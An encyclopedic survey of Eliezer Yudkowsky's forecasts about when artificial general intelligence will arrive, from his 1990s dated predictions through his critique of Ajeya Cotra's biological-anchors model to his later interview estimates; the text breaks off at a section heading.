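# Eliezer Yudkowsky's statements on when AGI will arrive

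## What dates did Yudkowsky give in the 1990s and early 2000s?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher who works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Since 1996 he has made public statements about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with the general range of abilities of a human mind. He named years as a teenager and in his early twenties but later mostly declined to, while still suggesting that AGI is probably near.

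In Yudkowsky's early writing, the singularity is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that follows. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent until it surpasses human ability. He also relies on Moore's law, the observed regular doubling of computing power, which takes 18 to 24 months in the versions relevant here.

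Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he described reading a sentence of Vinge's and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if a singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by that range. The young Yudkowsky's expectation of a singularity within a few decades was therefore in line with Vinge's.

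### The doubling series

Yudkowsky published "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996 and revised it for years. Version 1.2.5, which the link-sharing site Upcarta lists as Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dates from 27 May 2001. A blog post by Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduced its opening argument. Yudkowsky argued that computing speed doubles every two years because researchers do two years of work for each doubling, and asked what happens when the researchers are themselves programs running on the chips they improve.

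Suppose AIs reach human level and take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, as it would have taken people. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two years of work fit into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. The four-year figure assumes that the researchers speed up only when a doubling is complete. If their speed rises smoothly instead, the total is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

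The arithmetic is correct, but the sum is finite only under strong assumptions. The AIs' thinking has to speed up in step with the hardware, and every doubling has to take the same amount of thought. If each doubling took one and a half times as much thought as the last, the total would be eight years. If each took twice as much, doublings would keep arriving every two years, as in ordinary Moore's law. Thinking must also be the only thing that takes time. If building a factory and testing the chips added a fixed six months to each doubling, the sum would be infinite, and the doubling time would settle near six months, which is very fast but not a mathematical singularity. Finally, physics would have to permit endless doublings, though this assumption matters least, since even a dozen doublings in just under four years would make the AIs some 4,000 times faster than when they began.

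Getting a calendar date from this requires knowing when the AIs reach human level. Yudkowsky used then-current computing speeds, the then-current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and found that "the numbers match in: 2021". The wording better fits a reading in which computers match the brain's power in 2021 and the series then takes up to four more years, which would put the singularity at about 2025. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue of forecasts, instead counts this as a calculation of a singularity in 2021. Both readings assume that the software will be ready as soon as the hardware is, and Yudkowsky gives no argument for that in the opening of the essay.

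Right after giving the year 2021, Yudkowsky added that he personally would like to do it sooner. By 1998 he was writing that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He later said on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

### Forecasts, hopes and targets, 1999 to 2001

Some of the dates that followed are forecasts of what would probably happen, while others are targets Yudkowsky wanted to meet because he thought something worse was coming. People who quote them often don't distinguish between the two.

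Yudkowsky feared that someone would use nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble materials atom by atom, to destroy the planet, either by war or by releasing "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume everything. In *Major Technologies*, a mailing-list post of 5 January, Yudkowsky (1999) gave 2025 as the date by which it should "all be over", with a minimum of 2005 and a maximum of 2040. "Over" meant either a singularity or the end of the world, so this was not quite a forecast of AGI. He named grey goo as one of the two most likely ways for things to go wrong. He reasoned that nanotechnology would supply enough computing power for a seed AI, but that the program would then need months of debugging, and somebody would wreck the Earth in the meantime. He therefore saw humanity's main hope as an AI that arrived before nanotechnology.

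Elsewhere in 1999 he dated the two events separately, with a "most realistic estimate" of 2020 for a seed AI passing human level and before 2015 for nanotechnological war. He quoted that line against himself in a 2021 essay, discussed below. He expected nanotechnology itself even sooner. In another early essay, last updated when he was about twenty, he cited the engineer Eric Drexler's rough figure of 2013 and gave his own guess of "no later than 2010".

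These numbers put the war at least five years before the AI, which explains why his next dates were hopes rather than forecasts. In *The next 100 months*, posted in October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) gave what he called his "hoped-for timeline". Nothing much happens in it until 2007. On 8 January 2008, a seed AI starts running on spare computing time donated from around the planet. At 9 a.m. Eastern time it begins to rewrite itself wholesale, at 10 a.m. it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and by 2 p.m. the singularity has happened, with "No time to panic." He closed by saying that this was how things ought to be run. The five hours between the AI starting to rewrite itself and the singularity show how suddenly he thought it could happen.

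In *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target date of 2010 for completing a seed AI, "with 2005 being preferable". He said this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both move more slowly, and wrote that one could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. To go that fast, he wanted more than a private team. He proposed an open-source AI design, an industry that would grow up around it by selling AI as a tool for programmers, and a nonprofit institute to pay for the parts nobody else would.

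Within months, he marked large parts of the plan obsolete. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates this to 1 September 2000, after he had founded the institute and rethought the design of seed AI. In a note added to the plan, he explained that better understanding might make a seed AI possible with fewer resources, so that a private research team could build it and the industry might be unnecessary.

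The forecasts now moved earlier too. In January 2001 a correspondent, Jim Fehlinger, remarked that Yudkowsky's date had once been 2035 (if he remembered rightly), then 2025, and was now 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, did not dispute this. He answered that the range "still goes up to 2020", and that 2025 now lay ridiculously far beyond the point at which he expected the singularity. He listed his reasons for the shift:

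- He had stopped picturing the seed AI as a joint project of the whole human race, and believed he had worked out how to build it himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by "three or four orders of magnitude". Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain needs huge numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip could do one step after another.
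- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
- He had begun to ask by when he would need to act if he wanted to act before the singularity.

The second reason is a single revised guess, but it changes the date a lot. A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 is ten to thirteen doublings, or 15 to 27 years of Moore's law. Subtracting that from the essay's 2021 makes the hardware sufficient sometime between 1994 and 2006, roughly when he was writing. That left only the software, which the first reason suggests he thought he had in hand. The last reason concerns planning and is not evidence about when anything will happen.

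Others on the list were not convinced. Samantha Atkins asked where he had written this up, and where the plans for development, funding and staffing were. Yudkowsky replied the next day.

The institute's 2001 statement gives the same range. It predicted that the institute's "final-stage AI" would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but called this only a guess and said the date depended heavily on funding. In the 2001 version of "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky denied that he projected a date at all. He had a target of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year, while the institute hoped to finish in about 2008. He later recalled that his real guess in those years had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to "2005 to 2020" so that a singularity outside the range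 no longer seemed very likely. His denial is hard to reconcile with this account, which describes a fairly narrow forecast.

The forecast failed, since no one had built a smarter-than-human AI by the end of 2020 or fought a nanotechnological war by the end of 2015. Of the forecasts Yudkowsky made in these years, only the one from January 1999 is still open, because its outer limit is 2040.

### Whether the early errors count against him

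In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay whose message was that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, responded that June on the Effective Altruism Forum with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. The two examples he considered fairly clear-cut come from the 1990s and early 2000s: Yudkowsky's beliefs that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default kill everyone, and that a small team at the institute had a substantial chance of building AGI by about the same year.

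Garfinkel twice acknowledged that Yudkowsky was twenty when he wrote the nanotechnology essay. He still thought it relevant, because Yudkowsky had already thought a great deal about the question and because, then as now, he held with unusual confidence that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky, as far as he could tell, had never publicly taken these misses into account. When Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he discussed why he had been slow to see the danger in AI but not why his dates had been wrong.

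Garfinkel called the examples in his post cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He gave around a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something in the post. He later conceded that he had done little to weigh the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's originality and long experience, which left his main claim about deference under-supported.

Yudkowsky had addressed his early writing before the post appeared. A notice on his website told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happened to have the same name. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his December 2021 essay, is a dialogue arguing against forecasts that start from the computing power of the brain. In it, he has Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the institute, bring up "a certain teenaged futurist" who had AI timelines of his own. Yudkowsky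 grants that it is fair to acknowledge this and quotes the 1999 line about 2020 and 2015. But he declines to argue from it, because he dislikes people who get something wrong when young and then argue that nobody else could do better. He answers the complaint that the teenager gave no probabilities by saying that almost nobody did in 1999. He also credits the teenager with being wrong so plainly that he noticed, whereas a more dignified forecaster might have hidden the same bad reasoning inside a very wide probability distribution.

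This partly answers Garfinkel's complaint, because Yudkowsky had publicly admitted half a year earlier that the dates were wrong and the thinking behind them was bad. But he did so in an aside in a very long essay, and he did not explain there what he learned from expecting a nanotechnological catastrophe that never came.

One of the readers who defended Yudkowsky under the post wrote that anyone's opinions from that age would look foolish, and that Yudkowsky was open to the charge only because he had written his down. Garfinkel rejected the comparison, and he seems right to, since few people that age found an organisation and work on it for years because they expect the world to end within a decade. Another defender argued that people who break new ground will always have a mixed record, since those with a clean one have mostly made no large claims. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's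 arguments but a weaker reason to adopt his numbers, and Garfinkel was warning only against adopting the numbers.

The website's cut-off of 2001 for Yudkowsky's old way of thinking looks too early. Garfinkel quotes a page from about 2005 on which Yudkowsky was recruiting programmers for a seed AI. He wrote there that the project might get by with few people so long as they were brilliant, and that his current theory of AI was "considerably deeper" than the one he had published. The passage gives no year for AGI, but he still had the confidence in knowing how to build it that had led him to move his forecast forward to 2008.

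## Why does he reject forecasts based on the brain and evolution?

Yudkowsky based his forecast of 2021 in "Staring into the Singularity" on a comparison between computers and the brain. By 2021, he thought such comparisons could not show when AGI will arrive. He gave his reasons that December in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It mainly argues against a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

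Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As Scott Alexander explained in his blog review *Biological Anchors* (2022), she assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second and that a comparable AI would need ten times as many. She then estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Extrapolating from existing neural networks gave her 10³⁰, 10³³ or 10³⁶ operations, depending on how long the AI must wait to find out whether it did well. She added three estimates taken more directly from biology: the computing a brain does while growing up (10²⁴), a figure based on the size of the human genome (10³³), and the computing done by every nervous system in evolutionary history (10⁴¹). She weighted each estimate and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*,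 reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending to estimate when somebody could afford the training. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by about 2050 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra called these estimates "very much in flux" when she released the work in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*. A table in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives a median year of 2090 for her conservative assumptions and 2040 for her aggressive ones.

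### Moravec and the missing curves

Yudkowsky starts with a forecast from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does, scaled that up to the whole brain, and got ten trillion operations a second, which he expected supercomputers to reach by about 2010. The fastest machines passed that mark several years early (Japan's Earth Simulator ran at about 35 trillion in 2002, though Yudkowsky wrongly dates the milestone to 2008), but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky concludes that a forecaster can be right about the hardware and still learn nothing about when AI will come.

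The 2010 date in Yudkowsky's dialogue is when Moravec expected the first big machines to be powerful enough, but Moravec himself remembered giving a later date. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, wrote that *Mind Children* had put humanlike performance forty years off, or about 2028, on personal computers costing $10,000. He later raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion operations a second, which he expected a $1,000 machine to reach by about 2030, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The forecast he recalled is therefore still open, which makes the example much weaker as history. The reasoning is still flawed, because Moravec had to get from hardware as powerful as the brain to a working mind.

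Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI would take given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power. He is confident that AGI will come eventually because available computing power is rising and the amount required falls as knowledge grows, so at some point there will be enough. But nobody knows how high the requirement starts or how quickly it falls.

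He illustrates this with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Suppose the law is true, and someone guesses that destroying the world now takes an IQ of 200 and that the smartest people alive have an IQ of 190. They could predict that the danger begins in fifteen years, but the date would be worthless because the 200 is made up.

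Yudkowsky objects to the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, for a different reason. In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, and that by 2049 the same money would buy ten billion times a brain's computing power. Yudkowsky recalls asking him at a talk, in about 2004, why Moore's law would keep to its old pace for decades after AIs could do the research. (Yudkowsky's own doubling series had assumed that it would not.) Kurzweil replied that faster research by AIs was what would maintain that pace. Yudkowsky thought he had it backwards, since the old pace only reflects what human researchers have managed to do, and progress should speed up once something faster replaces them.

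### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky rejects forecasts based on the brain's computation because he thinks brains and chips use computation in quite different ways. Everyone knows this is true of energy, so nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the roughly 20 watts that the brain runs on. He argues that the comparison seems more reasonable for computation only because people know less about how brains and chips use it. He rejects the evolutionary estimate for the same reason, since researchers who think about how to design a mind are not searching the way natural selection did.

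Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had a good answer to this, which Alexander quotes. Karnofsky would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if there were no better measure. He thought something like this was true of computation. That is a reason to treat computation differently from electricity, but a weaker reason to expect AI to become human-like when it uses as much computation as the brain, an estimate that could still be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

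How much would such an error matter? Take some invented numbers, which are neither Yudkowsky's nor Cotra's. Available computing power doubles every 1.5 years, and the amount AGI requires halves every 2.5 years. The gap between them then shrinks by 1/1.5 + 1/2.5, or about 1.07 doublings a year. Now suppose the forecaster's starting requirement is wrong by a factor of a million, which is about 20 doublings:

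log₂(1,000,000) ÷ 1.07 ≈ 19 years

This helps Cotra's defenders, since an error that sounds fatal moves the date by only 19 years. But 19 years is also the difference between 2031 and 2050, which is most of what the two sides were arguing about. At these rates, Cotra's lowest and highest estimates of the training requirement, 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹, are 53 years apart. All of this also assumes that the rates are known. If the requirement halved every year, a ten-billionfold gap would close in 20 years instead of 31.

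### Platt's law and the back-test

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's date because it exactly fit a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050.

The rule holds only loosely. Alexander points out that Moravec's date of 2010 and Kurzweil's of 2023 were each 22 years away when they made their forecasts. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, and the fit was poor. It improved when he excluded every forecast for later than 2100, a step he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years out. Even a perfect fit would prove little, because if AGI arrives in 2035, everyone who said "thirty years" in 2005 was right. The worry behind the rule is that forecasters report whatever sounds reasonable, in which case their dates should get later as time passes. But Cotra (2022), in *Two-year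 update on my personal AI timelines*, reported that her median had moved earlier, from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040.

His more serious objection comes from applying one of Cotra's assumptions to the past. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing needed for a given task halves every two to three years. To Yudkowsky, this seemed to imply that someone limited to 2017 techniques could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computing, and that someone with 2006 techniques could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing DeepMind's AlphaGo used. He found both implications absurd, since researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computing would not have helped.

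The discussion that followed showed that the answer depends on how one measures. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, compared old and new chess programs. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning far more, by well over a thousandfold. But he agreed that more computing basically cannot bring the old programs up to modern strength. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm improves with computing only up to a point, and that much of a new algorithm's value is that it can use more.

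A halving time measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Because AGI had not been achieved, Cotra had to estimate how much compute it would take with the methods of 2020 before she could adjust for better algorithms. The back-test does not show that her estimate was wrong, but Yudkowsky was right that the history of algorithms gave her little help in making it.

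### What he concedes

Late in the dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out that two of Yudkowsky's claims seem to conflict. Yudkowsky has said that Cotra's method cannot provide even a rough latest date, because large networks might never reach human level however much computing they get. He has also said that her date is predictably too late. The character asks why her date couldn't be too early if the networks might never work.

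Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice to that." He separates his claim that the method gives very little information about when AGI will arrive from his claim that Cotra's dates are too late, which is based on his own way of thinking.

Nearly everything in the essay supports the first claim. For the second, he offers a short argument that he calls merely clever. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to AGI than to rerun evolution, which would take perhaps 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, cut that number by about ten orders of magnitude. Further discoveries should bring it closer to the number needed to run a single brain, and researchers have every incentive to look for them. But deep learning might also stall, with nothing to replace it for decades, and the next method might need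 more computing than the last, as deep learning did. Alexander noted that earlier forecasters had mostly erred by expecting AI too soon, so Yudkowsky was predicting an error in the opposite direction. Alexander also compared updating on Yudkowsky's view to updating on a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it, since Yudkowsky would say only that his median seemed to fall well before 2050.

Yudkowsky is more convincing when he denies that uncertainty favours later dates. A character called Humbali tells him that he might be wrong, so he should spread his probability more widely and thereby move his median back towards 2050. Yudkowsky responds with the example of someone whose median is 50,000 years away. That person has spread their probability very widely, but they are also something like 99% confident that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which nobody would call humble. Doubt about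 one's own forecast is a reason to move towards 2050 only if there is an independent reason to think 2050 is about right.

### Bounds, and what drives progress

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky conceded much of what Yudkowsky was attacking. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra had estimated, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. He valued her work as a way to bound timelines. On her projections, developers could afford training runs by 2060 about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had forty years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford as many operations as all the animals in history have performed. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. He translated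 this into a 50% chance by that year, and he gave a two-in-three chance by 2100.

This argument is much harder to dismiss with the 20-watt comparison because it assumes only that engineers with vast resources can do about as well as evolution did. It works better as a limit on how late AI will arrive than on how early. Karnofsky also wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of its arrival by 2036 above 50%. The supply of computing power does little to support that view, since someone might at any time find a method that needs less.

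Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, questioned Yudkowsky's three factors. In a comment under the essay, he noted that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. He also argued that computing power produces much of the knowledge, because researchers who have more of it can run more experiments and try methods that would have been useless on smaller machines. If so, growth in knowledge can be partly predicted from growth in computing power. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that software might still change the requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably. Shulman persuaded Alexander, who ended his 2022 review by saying that Cotra's work had moved his views by slightly more than zero.

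### Which assumptions held

Four years later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and found that her general picture had held up very well. Progress had come largely from bigger data centres, and she had been close on both spending and the price of computing. But she had expected the efficiency of algorithms to grow by about 30% a year, and it had tripled every year. With hardware included, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold expected by Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023.

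That is enough to explain the date. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the assumed requirement of 10³³ was ten billion times larger. Closing that gap takes 18 years if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but under ten if it grows 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later still, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When John Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's version of the model, the corrected forecast for AGI was 2030.

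Yudkowsky can claim some credit for singling out the number that failed. When his Open Philanthropy character mentions the halving time of two to three years, Yudkowsky jokes that he had been wondering which adjustable number let the model come out at thirty years. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. She took it from a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, and lengthened it because she thought progress on harder tasks would be slower. Progress was faster, because harder tasks left more room for improvement. But her adjustment was not the main problem, since even halving every 16 months means efficiency grows by only about 70% a year.

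He also wanted people to throw the whole model away, which now looks like bad advice, since replacing one number with a better one brings the model's forecast close to what many forecasters expect. But nobody had the better number in 2020, which is roughly what he meant when he said that timing is hard to predict until the end is near.

Alexander's verdict is also mixed. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method so large that no allowance for better algorithms could cover it, and no such change had appeared by 2026. But he had also reasoned that AGI would arrive before Cotra's date, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people found something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly, and that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect AGI before 2050.

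### Two guesses about deep learning

In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can really predict when AGI will arrive should be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. He did not claim to have that ability, but he made two technical guesses that readers can now check.

The first was that gains from scaling up the GPT design would level off. If developers scaled that design unchanged to the size Cotra estimated for the brain and trained it with the methods of the day, he mostly suspected that its loss, meaning its error in predicting text, would stop falling "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". It would behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". GPT-4 did not exist until later, and OpenAI released it in 2023. Nobody has run quite this experiment, which would need a network thousands of times larger than GPT-3, but the limited evidence goes against him. Alexander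 reports that the scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing used in training and a model's performance, have mostly held.

The large gains developers got from 2024 by training models to reason at length before answering do not show that Yudkowsky's guess was right. This training was not part of the recipe he described, and the plain recipe may have been running out as a way to make models more useful. But his guess was about loss, and better reasoning does not show that loss had stopped falling. He made the guess to show that Cotra could not set even a rough latest date, because the approach her forecast assumed might stall. Developers kept the large networks and gradient descent, built the new methods on top of them, and did not stall. When Alexander wrote, AI systems could already do tasks that take people hours and were close to managing a full day's work.

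The second guess concerned mixture-of-experts, a design in which a network has many specialised parts but uses only a few at a time. Yudkowsky did not expect it to succeed, and added that he would not have drawn attention to it if he had. It has since become a standard way to build large language models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and uses about 37 billion of them for each piece of text. Yudkowsky had said that if he was wrong about mixture-of-experts, its success would illustrate his broader point that researchers keep finding ways to train with less computation. It does, but this is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and Cotra's model already included such gains, although it underestimated them.

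## How soon has he said AGI may come since he stopped naming years?

By 2016 Yudkowsky would no longer say even whether AGI was close. In an interview that year with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, published on Scientific American's blog network, he said he cared about only one threshold, the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He said this threshold should not be far above human level, since humans can do computer science. Beyond that he had no idea where it was, and nobody had a graph of progress towards it, so it was not "known to be near, nor known to be far". He added that ignorance calls for a wide range of dates and doesn't justify confidence that AGI is far away.

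His later remarks lean towards soon, though he kept saying that nobody can know.

### No fire alarm

In his essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance is a reason to act early. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended to be unconcerned. In a group, everyone tries to look calm while checking whether the others look worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for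 doing so.

He argues that there may be signs that AGI is coming but no clear alarm, because people can dispute any sign short of AGI itself. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought. AlphaGo worried him more because its methods were fairly general, but he did not know whether an AI Go champion reliably comes ten years before AGI, and he thought nobody else did either. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it, or once their own work stopped feeling hard, but by then it could be too late to prepare.

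He also argues that experts misjudge breakthroughs that are only a few years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and about three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky concludes that experts who say "fifty years" mostly mean "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. He thinks outsiders do even worse, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows and outsiders judge by what they know themselves.

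The Wright story is sound, since Wilbur admitted it himself in a 1908 speech. The Fermi story is weaker. It comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%. That estimate was not much of a mistake, and Fermi soon began testing the idea himself. Szilard had filed a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, so at least one physicist did see it coming. Yudkowsky answers that even if such people exist, nobody else knows to listen to them. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. He admitted at first that he had not kept the citation, but left out that caveat when he repeated the story in 2023.

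Both are also cases in which the expert turned out to be too pessimistic. Plenty of people said flight was decades away when it was, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and researchers have been expecting fusion power within a few decades since the 1950s. One reader of the essay pointed out that even a perfect forecaster would produce some stories like Wright's. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect twenty more rolls, and should still expect twenty just before the 1 comes up. Suppose that flight had the same small chance of arriving each year and that fifty years was the median wait. The chance that it would arrive within two years was then

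1 − 0.5^(2/50) ≈ 2.7%

An honest forecast of "fifty years" should therefore be this badly wrong about one time in 37. A couple of famous examples from the whole history of technology show that an expert's "fifty years" does little to protect against surprise, but they don't show that experts are this wrong more often than one time in 37.

His evidence about AI researchers is more direct. At a conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50 to 60%. He took the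 silence to mean that the panel had no real model behind its long-range view. The Winograd prediction seems to have only narrowly held, since language models reached about 90% in mid-2019.

He also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 121 years until machines could do every occupation, but 44 years until they could do every task. Commenters replied that the researchers asked about occupations had just estimated dates for a series of particular jobs, which probably pushed their final answer later. That makes the gap easier to understand, but an answer that changes by 77 years with the wording is still not very informative.

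He does not give a date for AGI in the essay. He says that confident predictions rarely work beyond a year or two, and he gives "a significant chunk" of probability to a secret project that outsiders hardly notice until it succeeds. A commenter described him as "vaguely implying a shorter timeline", which seems fair.

### Why he names no year

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat with invited guests, most of them anonymous. In the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), he mentions AGI's timing mostly in passing. While explaining that DeepMind would probably get there first and that others would follow within a year or two, he remarked that he did not have "very long timelines". The transcript's probability estimate comes from Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, whom the preface quotes as giving about 85% for AGI by 2070. Soares also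 extended the fire-alarm argument. When a technology is very far off, experts can point to specific technical hurdles, and he thought AI had left that stage a few years earlier. After that stage, it is hard to tell whether a technology is near or moderately far off. He would not have been shocked to hear in two years that some group was on the brink of AGI, but he also thought it might take twenty.

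By then Yudkowsky was less sure that self-improvement was the threshold to watch. Systems had become general through more computing power, with surprisingly little design work. He could imagine an AI staying somewhat above human level for a while before any runaway improvement began, so AGI and superintelligence might arrive at different times.

Three months later, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he explained why he gives no dates. He called naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had intuitions about timing, but feared that turning them into probabilities and relying on those would make his reasoning worse. He also said that thinking about timelines is bad for people's mental health, and that others seemed to have less resistance than he did. He had never tried to make himself produce a median year.

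He did not think this excused him, because anyone who plans treats some dates as more likely than others, so he must either have an implicit probability distribution or be acting incoherently. He then conceded that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050. He also said that he sets his private estimate a little later than his first impression, because events have tended to come more slowly than he expects.

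The essay also mentions 2040. Yudkowsky allows that the world might end through a method as inefficient as gradient descent, in which case it would have ended before anyone developed a better one, which "means the world probably ended before say 2040(???)". The remark is easy to misquote, because the date is for the end of the world and applies only if developers are still using gradient descent when it comes. It commits him to little. For example, if he gave that case even odds and was 80% sure of the date within it (both numbers are invented), he would be giving a 40% chance to the world ending that way by 2040, plus whatever chance he gave to other methods. The remark is more informative now than it was in 2021, because developers still use gradient descent and the condition looks likelier to hold.

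### Three years, or fifteen

In February 2023, the hosts of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky how close the world was to an AI that could build a smarter AI, and he replied, "How the heck would I know?" (*Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, 2023). When they asked again near the end of the interview, he said it could be three years or 15, or 16 if AI research went through the slump he was hoping for. He was "not really seeing 50" unless some giant catastrophe hit civilisation first.

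His estimates were for human extinction, which he expects soon after superintelligence, so superintelligence would have to come somewhat earlier. They run from 2026 to 2039, counting from the date of the interview. But he said only "could be", which doesn't exclude other dates, and he came close to ruling out only a date fifty years away. He was more confident that ChatGPT itself was harmless. He did not really think its line of technology would end the world, though he allowed that it might "in like GPT-7".

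He came closer to an estimate a year later, when Tom Lamont interviewed him for The Guardian in February 2024. TweakTown's *Experts warn how AI could destroy humankind in just two years* repeated his answer. He said that, if forced to give probabilities, he had a sense that humanity's remaining time "looks more like five years than 50 years". He added that it could be two years or ten, which gives a range of 2026 to 2034. The comparison with 50 is loose, since the midpoint between five and 50 is about 27 years by subtraction and about 16 by ratio. His upper figure had dropped from about 15 years to ten, but the change may mean little because these were spoken answers to a question he dislikes.

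### The book and the forecasts of 2026

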